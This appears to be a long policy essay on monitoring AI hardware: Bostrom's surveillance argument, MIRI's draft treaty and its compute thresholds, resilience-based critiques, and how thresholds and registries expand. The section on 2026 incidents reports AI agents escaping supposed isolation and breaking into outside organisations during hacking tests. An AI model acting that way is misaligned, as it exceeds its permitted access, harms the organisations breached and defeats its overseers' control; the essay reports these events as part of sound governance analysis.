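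He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings and alerts an official to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion, which he puts at less than 1% of world output.

But Bostrom also says that targeted measures can give partial protection when the dangerous ingredients are scarce. In biology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. A know-your-customer rule for companies that rent out AI chips is similar. His argument therefore favours narrow monitoring as long as dangerous AI needs a data centre, and broad monitoring only if a gaming PC is enough. AI chips are currently more like enriched uranium, which is hard to get, than glass, which is easy to get, but this is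 becoming less true as training costs fall.

In some scenarios, the surveillance would have to be in place before a dangerous invention, because there would be no time to build it afterwards. A government that waited for proof that home computers were dangerous might then be too late. But the same reasoning would support preparing for any technology that someone can imagine.

Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the harms of surveillance, which he considers serious and already well known, but he accepts that a full assessment would include them. His paper describes when extreme surveillance might be warranted and doesn't recommend introducing it now. The economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier draft in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), where he doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

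### From all GPUs to eight

In the magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made the best-known demand for wide tracking of AI hardware. He called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and limit how much compute anyone may use for training, with no exceptions for militaries. He also wrote, "Track all GPUs sold." Taken literally, this would include about 40 million gaming cards a year, but the sentence appears among demands about large clusters, so he may have meant only the chips that go into them. He also wanted the training limit to fall over the years as algorithms improved, and a limit that keeps falling will eventually reach home computers.

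The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggests that international monitoring might begin with anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Those were data-centre chips such as the H100, which cost about $30,000 each. Eight RTX 4090 gaming cards have less computing capacity than three H100s, so even a home with eight of them would be well under the limit.

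*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book, doubles the limit to 16 H100-equivalents. It describes this limit as probably safe "for some time yet" and presents all its numbers as guesses that need more study.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's researchers developed the treaty further in November 2025 and have revised it since. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task).

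Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would register its location, chip types, serial numbers and connections, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the coalition would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban post-training (further training after a model's main training run) above 10^23 FLOP. This limit is lower because people already have copies of many powerful models. The coalition can't stop them from using those copies, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

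How long it takes to reach each limit depends on the hardware:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved)

Sixteen H100s running at half their 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 14.5 days.

| Size of training run | Rule that begins there | 16 H100s | One card a fifth as fast as an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
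| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 14.5 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | 145 days | 32 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 4 years | 317 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the threshold at which all training is banned. They assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers and the 30% of peak speed that Sastry and colleagues consider realistic, the times would be 24 days and 6.6 years. Under either estimate, someone with 16 unregistered H100s could exceed the monitoring threshold within weeks and the limit on post-training within months, but would need years to reach the ban on all training.

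Monitoring under the agreement would be very intrusive for the developers it reached. They would have to submit their training code and give supervised access to all their training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing. The inspectors couldn't take storage devices away, and the facility would log their access. Scher and colleagues recognise that the data might include health records, trade secrets or banking details, and count leaks among the agreement's risks. A hospital that trained a large model on patient records might have to show them to inspectors from two governments, unless it got one of the exemptions for medical technology.

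Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor consumer computers. They doubt it is feasible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". To avoid needing such monitoring, they would restrict AI research. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and conclude that the size of the smallest cluster a government must monitor would have to fall just as fast. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold would reach a single RTX 4090 in about three and a half years.

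According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short overview of the agreement, the restricted research includes decentralised training, more efficient AI chips, and methods that dramatically reduce the compute needed for superintelligence. Restricting this work would avoid the need to monitor gamers' hardware, but it would put the burden on researchers. The coalition would interview the people capable of such work, perhaps tens of thousands of them, and encourage whistleblowers to report violations. Even people who don't care about hardware might consider these measures a serious loss of freedom.

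### Who would be covered

Almost nobody would reach these limits at home. Adapting a downloaded model with 8 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text, would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is one two-thousandth of the amount that triggers monitoring. The single card in the table could do this in around 13 hours. MIRI says the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use, and compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

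Small organisations could cross the monitoring threshold by renting chips. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 5,600 H100-hours at half the chip's peak speed, which would cost around $14,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. A graduate student with a modest grant might therefore need permission from two governments. INTELLECT-1 and Phi-4 would have needed approval. The ban would have stopped GPT-4, which used 20 times the permitted compute, and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used four to five times the permitted amount.

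The current draft's definition of a cluster also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the combined total of 16 H100s. Some desktop products have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them reaches this limit with much less computing power than 16 H100s have.

| Product | Number needed to exceed the speed limit | Number needed to exceed the memory limit |
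|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 14 |
| DGX Spark | 127 | 11 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4070 | 136 | 107 |

An office with 11 DGX Sparks or a film studio with 14 workstation cards could therefore have a covered cluster, if the regulator counts the memory a DGX Spark shares between its processors. The draft covers chips that are "physically co-located", and it lets regulators include hardware not designed for AI if someone could repurpose it effectively. On a literal reading, that could include a large internet café with 107 mid-range gaming PCs.

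Chips also count together if their owners network them to work on one task, wherever the chips are. If 48 people trained a model over the internet on their RTX 4090s, their home computers would form a covered cluster. This rule helps close the gap that internet training leaves in narrow monitoring. But to enforce it, a government would have to identify the participants or shut down the organisers.

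Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. One RTX 4090 is well below that threshold, but three together are just above it. The draft doesn't make clear whether a shop should add up the cards in an order. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of all such sales but left it out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have registered the clusters.

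In online discussions, readers challenged the choice of hardware. One objected that the book's supplement compared the H100 with ordinary processors, when the nearest consumer product is a gaming GPU. A contributor to the supplement replied that both comparisons mattered, because having to ban the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", whereas banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. He expected the treaty to control Nvidia's desktop GPUs for AI and thought the best consumer cards were probably within a factor of ten of an H100, but said he held his views on the exact boundary weakly. His answer would allow governments more control than the draft treaty, which exempts small numbers of cards.

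Another reader suggested raising the limit from 16 H100s to 64, because 16 would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. One of the agreement's authors replied that the difference came mainly from their lower limit on training, 10^24 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26.

A low limit also requires a more thorough search. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Governments would look for these small clusters using sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and short-notice inspections.

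### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and reject the assumption that it will soon become a superintelligence beyond human control. They contrast nonproliferation, which limits who has powerful models, with resilience, which makes society better at preventing and absorbing harm regardless of who has them.

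They object to nonproliferation partly because a government has to control ever more people as training gets cheaper. They also think it makes society brittle. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep a dangerous model secret, a single leak can defeat the whole policy. Resilience puts the defences closer to the harm. Email services can filter fraudulent messages whether or not a machine wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, all without the government knowing who owns a graphics card.

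Jeremy Howard fears that restricting powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies. He also argues that most people would use the technology well, and that society is safer if they can all study it and build defences. Adam Thierer's objection to "mass surveillance regimes" applies most strongly to a scheme like Bostrom's panopticon, which would need every major government to join and none to abuse it.

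Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, there may be a dangerous period before they fix every important system. This is a fair point about what people can do with AI, but it supports monitoring home computers only if attackers would use those computers. Resilience still helps against attackers whom the monitoring misses.

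The two sides disagree mainly about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary safeguards can control AI, which would make even MIRI's limits on universities excessive. But if MIRI is right that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, email filters and software updates wouldn't prevent that, and resilience couldn't replace control of the largest clusters.

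### What the incidents of 2026 add

Events in 2026 strengthened calls for outside checks on frontier developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

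The incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe them as failures of ordinary security. Companies or countries that agreed to slow down would also want proof that their rivals were doing the same. But the agents belonged to a few large developers, and Amodei's evaluators would work inside the companies. A regulator would have learned nothing about the agents from a list of everyone who owned a gaming PC.

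### Does a small chance of catastrophe outweigh a certain intrusion?

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, because societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought almost everyone would reject Yudkowsky's proposals if the risk were about 1% and accept them if it were above 50%.

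The total risk is the wrong number for deciding whether to monitor everyone, though. A broad scheme deserves credit only for the risk it removes beyond what narrow monitoring would remove:

extra benefit = p × r × L

Suppose the chance of catastrophe with narrow monitoring in place (p) is 10%, the fraction of that chance that broad monitoring would remove (r) is one in a thousand, and the loss (L) is 8 billion lives. The extra benefit of broad monitoring, p × r × L, is then 800,000 lives on average. If p is 1%, it is 80,000. Many people would accept a registry of graphics cards for a benefit of that size, so a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh an intrusion that is certain.

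But nobody knows r. If the danger comes only from the largest clusters, r is close to zero for gaming PCs and phones, however large p is. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and r is even harder to estimate. If both numbers are guesses, multiplying them by 8 billion lives can justify almost any intrusion.

The monitoring would also have to work extremely well if one successful attempt were enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 people try, and the system has a 99% chance of catching each of them in time. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of catching all 100. Raising that to 99% would require a 99.99% chance of catching each person. A system that missed a few people would still be valuable against attacks that each killed thousands, but it would offer little security against a single fatal mistake, which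 is the danger that most worries MIRI.

### Could the surveillance be as dangerous?

The same calculation must also include the harm surveillance could cause. In the example with p at 10%, broad monitoring lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. Raising the chance of something equally bad by the same amount would cancel that benefit. If a permanent worldwide dictatorship is a tenth as bad as extinction, an added risk of one in 1,000 would be enough to cancel it. That doesn't seem far-fetched for a system that watches everyone, given how many people twentieth-century dictatorships killed with much cruder tools. Critics of Bostrom add that surveillance could radicalise people, creating more of the threats it is meant to stop.

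Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement's controls on chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. They suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. This is a serious reply to Howard, who also fears concentrated power but expects regulation to cause it. Their argument justifies monitoring the companies that might build such a system, but not their customers.

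The danger also depends on what the system records. A dictator would gain little from a register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, most of which belong to companies and universities. A live report from every home computer could help him find organisers, journalists and their sources. Bostrom's panopticon would be worse. It would need powerful AI to interpret the recordings, so whoever controlled the large data centres could also come to control the surveillance.

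## Would narrow monitoring stay narrow?

Narrow monitoring would probably spread unless the law that created it made expansion difficult. Faster chips and larger training runs would push more people and companies over a fixed threshold. Regulators might also lower the threshold, because dangerous capabilities need less compute each year. Faster chips alone probably wouldn't bring an ordinary gaming PC over even a low threshold until the 2030s, but a falling threshold could in under three years. Officials might also find new uses for records they already hold.

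### Faster chips

The draft agreement by MIRI's researchers covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The RTX 5090, the top gaming card that Nvidia released in January 2025, has a peak speed of about 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 990 trillion for an H100. Matching 16 H100s therefore takes about 38 cards. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit speed of AI hardware has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The time until one card reaches the limit is:

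years = doubling time × log₂(16 × H100 speed ÷ card speed)

At Epoch's rate, this is 12 years after the RTX 5090's release, or 2037.

Other estimates of the rate give very different dates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. This rate is faster partly because the study covered only Nvidia and counted a chip's special AI circuits together with its ordinary ones. Gaming cards have recently improved much more slowly. The RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090, which came out 2.3 years earlier. At that pace, speed would double every 6.7 years.

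| Assumed pace | Doubling time | One card reaches the limit | Four cards in one PC reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre chips | 1.43 years | 2032 | 2029 |
| Epoch's rate for AI hardware | 2.3 years | 2037 | 2032 |
| RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 | 6.7 years | about 2060 | about 2047 |

The last row depends on a single product change, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep gaming cards well behind its data-centre chips, so 2037 is a reasonable middle guess. Power use wouldn't rule out that date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the energy efficiency of general graphics chips doubles every 2.7 years. At that rate, a card 38 times as fast as the RTX 5090 would draw about a kilowatt in 2037, less than many kettles.

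Small offices would reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's DGX Station, a desktop machine with a data-centre chip, is already about two and a half times as fast as an H100. At Epoch's rate, a successor would match 16 H100s around 2031.

### Larger training runs

Laws that set a threshold for training runs will cover many more models within a few years. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. They came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. One forecast is that the total will reach 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

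xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection falls to about 60 if investment stalls and rises to over 500 if it booms. A few large companies may train most of these models, so the number of developers should grow more slowly.

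Smaller organisations will be able to cross the thresholds as computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^25 FLOP now costs about $23 million, assuming $2.50 an hour for an H100 working at 30% of its peak speed. Epoch's hardware trends imply that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If rental prices fall at the same rate, the same run will cost less than $1 million in ten years, which a university department might be able to afford.

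One solution is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. A relative threshold would keep regulators' workload steady, but it would release models from oversight because a competitor had trained something bigger, even if the released models were still dangerous. Companies also often keep the size of their largest runs secret, so regulators would have to collect that figure themselves.

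Another solution is to add a cost threshold. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe how California's legislature did this in a 2024 bill. The first version covered any model above 10^26 FLOP, while the final one also required the computing to cost more than $100 million. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $235 million today and would fall below $100 million in two and a half years. Had the governor not vetoed the bill, it would then have stopped covering runs of that size without an amendment.

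### How the law allows for updates

The AI Act requires the European Commission to change the Act's threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Ansari points out that the Act provides no formula for these changes. It also doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The European Parliament or the member states can block a change. The Commission can already widen the law's reach without changing the threshold, by applying the stricter duties to an individual model below it based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users.

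California passed a different law in 2025, which also starts at 10^26 FLOP but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. This procedure is slower than the European one and makes it harder for a regulator to extend its own powers. The revenue test also protects universities and hobbyists from the heaviest duties, however fast their computers become.

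Pistillo and colleagues think a compute threshold should only trigger closer scrutiny and needs a mechanism for updating. A threshold used this way does less harm when it becomes outdated, because crossing it leads to questions rather than an automatic ban.

### Pressure to lower the threshold

Efficiency gains create the strongest pressure to lower a threshold. If MIRI's limit were cut to a third each year to keep up with these gains, and gaming cards got 36% faster each year, a single top card would reach the limit in mid-2028, about 2.6 years after the draft appeared. With a fixed limit, that would happen in 2037. Repeatedly lowering the threshold therefore endangers household privacy much more than faster hardware does.

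Loopholes also create pressure to lower the threshold. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A regulator who wanted to cover the fine-tuning of models trained with 10^26 FLOP might have to lower the threshold to 10^24. A developer could also train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stayed below the threshold. Lowering the threshold is a clumsy response to that trick, because requiring developers to report the large model would expose the trick just as well.

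A government can sometimes lower the threshold for a single danger. The revoked American order on AI required reports on most models only if their training used more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a biological weapon, the threshold was 10^23. A training run of that size costs about $235,000 today, so the rule could have applied to university laboratories, but it did not cover small language models or image generators. Ansari cites a warning that lowering general thresholds far enough to include small dangerous models would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

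The US government extended its export controls to a gaming card a year after introducing them, although their purpose was never to monitor gamers.

### New uses for old records

The European Union's Eurodac database holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. When it began operating in January 2003, governments could use it only to work out which country should handle a person's claim. In 2013 EU legislators agreed to let police search it from July 2015 when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. In 2024 they added photographs of faces and lowered the minimum age for fingerprinting from 14 to six. Legislators made these changes lawfully and openly, as they found more reasons to use a database that already existed.

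In the United States, officials went further without asking Congress for a new law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask a secret court for business records needed in terrorism investigations. From May 2006, the court approved orders that made phone companies give the National Security Agency records of their customers' calls in bulk. The judges accepted that all the records were relevant because some might be. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden's documents in June 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection. Congress passed a law to end it the next month.

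Something similar has already happened with AI chips, on a much smaller scale. Nvidia first offered its Fleet Intelligence software as an option, and less than a year later it announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to use it. Tax inspectors or trade negotiators might likewise want to use a government registry of data-centre chips to find out exactly how much hardware each company owned.

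Germany's toll system for trucks shows that limits on the use of records can last. The system records where trucks travel on motorways. Since it began in 2005, the law has allowed the authorities to use the data only for tolls. The law explicitly stops the police from seizing the data under other laws. Between 2008 and 2013, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on the motorways. Investigators couldn't use the toll records, so they set up their own number-plate readers and caught him in June 2013. The head of the federal criminal police asked for access to toll data, but legislators kept the ban.

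The ban on other uses held, but the toll came to cover more vehicles. It originally applied to trucks of at least 12 tonnes. The government lowered the threshold to 7.5 tonnes in 2015, and since July 2024 the toll has applied to most goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. So a law that strictly limits what officials may do with chip records would still need a separate limit on whose chips they may record.

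### Who would hold the registry and the off-switch?

Any wider scheme would also give more power to whoever ran it. Sastry and colleagues note that control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, even though a few companies make the chips and own most of the large data centres. Those companies don't seem to use their position for political purposes. A government with authority over large amounts of compute might do so, and powerful companies might try to influence that government for their own benefit. If regulation protects established developers from competitors, as Howard fears, some of the pressure to widen the rules might come from the industry.

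An off-switch gives a government much more power than a registry does, because the government can stop people from using their hardware instead of just knowing what they own. Ansari describes a licensing design that would cut a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. The licensing bill that Congressman Bill Foster plans for 2027 could give the US government this kind of power over advanced chips abroad. A country that ran its hospitals and banks on such chips would then depend on the US government's goodwill, even if it had broken no agreement.

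Ansari also cites work by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on countries with little compute. Those in the "Compute South" have some AI hardware but are less able than the leading countries to shape how AI develops. Those in the "Compute Desert" have so little that they can hardly influence AI through rules on compute. Both groups would have to live with AI systems and thresholds that other governments had chosen. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a milder model, since it inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states and can't switch off a reactor.

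Several governments could share control of the off-switch, so that none could use it alone. The designers of the guarantee processor suggest requiring approval from all or a majority of a chosen group. A unanimity rule would protect importing countries from pressure by a single government, but it would also let an offender's ally block any action. A majority rule would prevent one member from blocking action, but countries outside the group would still have no vote. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing control.

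Academic researchers face a similar problem within their own countries. Most rent their chips, so a provider that misunderstood the rules could end a project by suspending an account. Ansari lists suppressing academic and open-source research among the ways governments could abuse central control. Suppressing this research would also harm safety, because outside researchers often find faults that developers missed. A high threshold protects researchers better than a promise to treat them well, because they don't need permission to work below it.

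### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for governing compute. They don't discuss the three kinds of growth in these terms, but the guardrails differ a good deal in how well they would prevent each one.

| Guardrail | More owners cross a fixed threshold | Regulators lower the threshold | Officials reuse the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI compute | Helps if the definition of "small-scale" rises with hardware | Protects the exempt machines | Keeps exempt owners out of the records |
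| Use privacy-preserving methods | Reduces the harm to each new owner, but not their number | May make a lower threshold easier to accept | Leaves less to reuse |
| Use prior controls only where justified | Gives a reason to stop covering models that have proved safe | Requires evidence that smaller runs are dangerous | Rules out minor purposes, but perhaps not national security |
| Review the rules regularly | Can raise the threshold | Can lower it | Can expose new uses or approve them |
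| Add legal safeguards | Can require updates | Can require a vote by legislators | Can forbid new uses and let owners go to court |

Sastry and colleagues accept that if governments follow their advice to exclude small-scale computing, a growing number of risky capabilities will run on hardware that nobody monitors. They propose using the largest computers, while these are still ahead, to develop defences against what people will later be able to do on small ones. The exclusion could become hard to justify politically if those defences aren't ready in time.

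Privacy-preserving methods, such as hardware that reports only whether a developer followed a rule, give the best protection against reuse because officials can't repurpose data they never received. But these methods could also encourage wider monitoring. A minister who wanted to extend a scheme to home computers could say that each machine would send only a yes or a no, and many people who would have refused to share a full record of their activity might agree to that. A later update could then change what the machines check for, as critics of phone scanning feared.

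Sastry and colleagues would allow controls in advance only where punishment afterwards isn't enough, for example because a disaster would be too large for anyone to compensate. This test would rule out using a chip registry to look for unpaid taxes. It offers less protection against the security services, since Sastry and colleagues say that national security risks often justify controls in advance, and officials can interpret that purpose broadly, as the American phone records show.

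They want regulators to review their rules at least once a year, including the thresholds, the methods of detecting violations and whether the scheme is achieving its goals. They expect some reviews to tighten the rules and others to loosen them. They base this on the American programme for dangerous germs and toxins, which must review its list at least every two years. In 2012 officials removed the fungi that cause valley fever and added the SARS coronavirus.

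American export controls have also both tightened and loosened. The 2023 revision added the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that more recent changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. But the RTX 4090 is still controlled, even though the government is now willing to consider allowing sales of far more powerful chips to China. Large companies lobby for the exemptions worth most to them, while few people lobby for gamers. Regular review is therefore a weak protection for small owners unless someone at the regulator is assigned to represent them, as Sastry and colleagues suggest for consumers.

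They propose legal safeguards that would limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may request and whom it may regulate. They also want public reports, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and access to the courts, and prefer to put these safeguards in statute. A later legislature could still repeal them, but it would have to do so openly.

### Ceilings and expiry dates

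A statute could let regulators raise the threshold on their own but require a vote of the legislature to lower it, so that they couldn't widen the scheme by themselves. It could also require the threshold for a cluster to be at least 1,000 times the speed of the fastest gaming card on sale. That minimum would be about 420 H100-equivalents today and would rise automatically as gaming cards improved.

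American gun law has a similar ceiling. Since 1986, federal law has forbidden the government to set up a registry of guns or gun owners through new regulations. Officials can still trace a gun found at a crime scene, but they often have to go through the manufacturer and the shop that sold it. The rule has lasted four decades because many gun owners vote on the issue. A ban on registering consumer GPUs would have fewer committed defenders, and it would slow the response if home computers did become dangerous. That delay would be worth accepting as long as there is little evidence of such a danger and the legislature can act quickly if it appears.

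An expiry date forces legislators to decide again whether a scheme is worth keeping. Section 215 had one, and Congress extended it several times while many members didn't know how the National Security Agency was using it. After the Snowden revelations, the deadline of 1 June 2015 gave critics the leverage to end bulk collection. Congress let the section lapse in March 2020. The expiry date was useful only once legislators knew what they were renewing, so a hardware law should require an independent public report before each renewal vote.

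The AI Act's version is weaker. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 but renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Ending the power unless both voted to keep it would put the burden on those who wanted to continue. The law should also require officials to delete the records when a scheme ends. Otherwise, officials could keep using the registry even though nobody was allowed to update it.

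Expiry dates work better for reporting duties than for controls built into chips. A legislature can end a reporting duty on a fixed day, but a built-in off-switch stays in the chip for as long as the chip is used, and a later government could start using the switch again. A legislature that wants to be able to end a scheme should therefore require much stronger evidence for hardware controls than for reporting duties.
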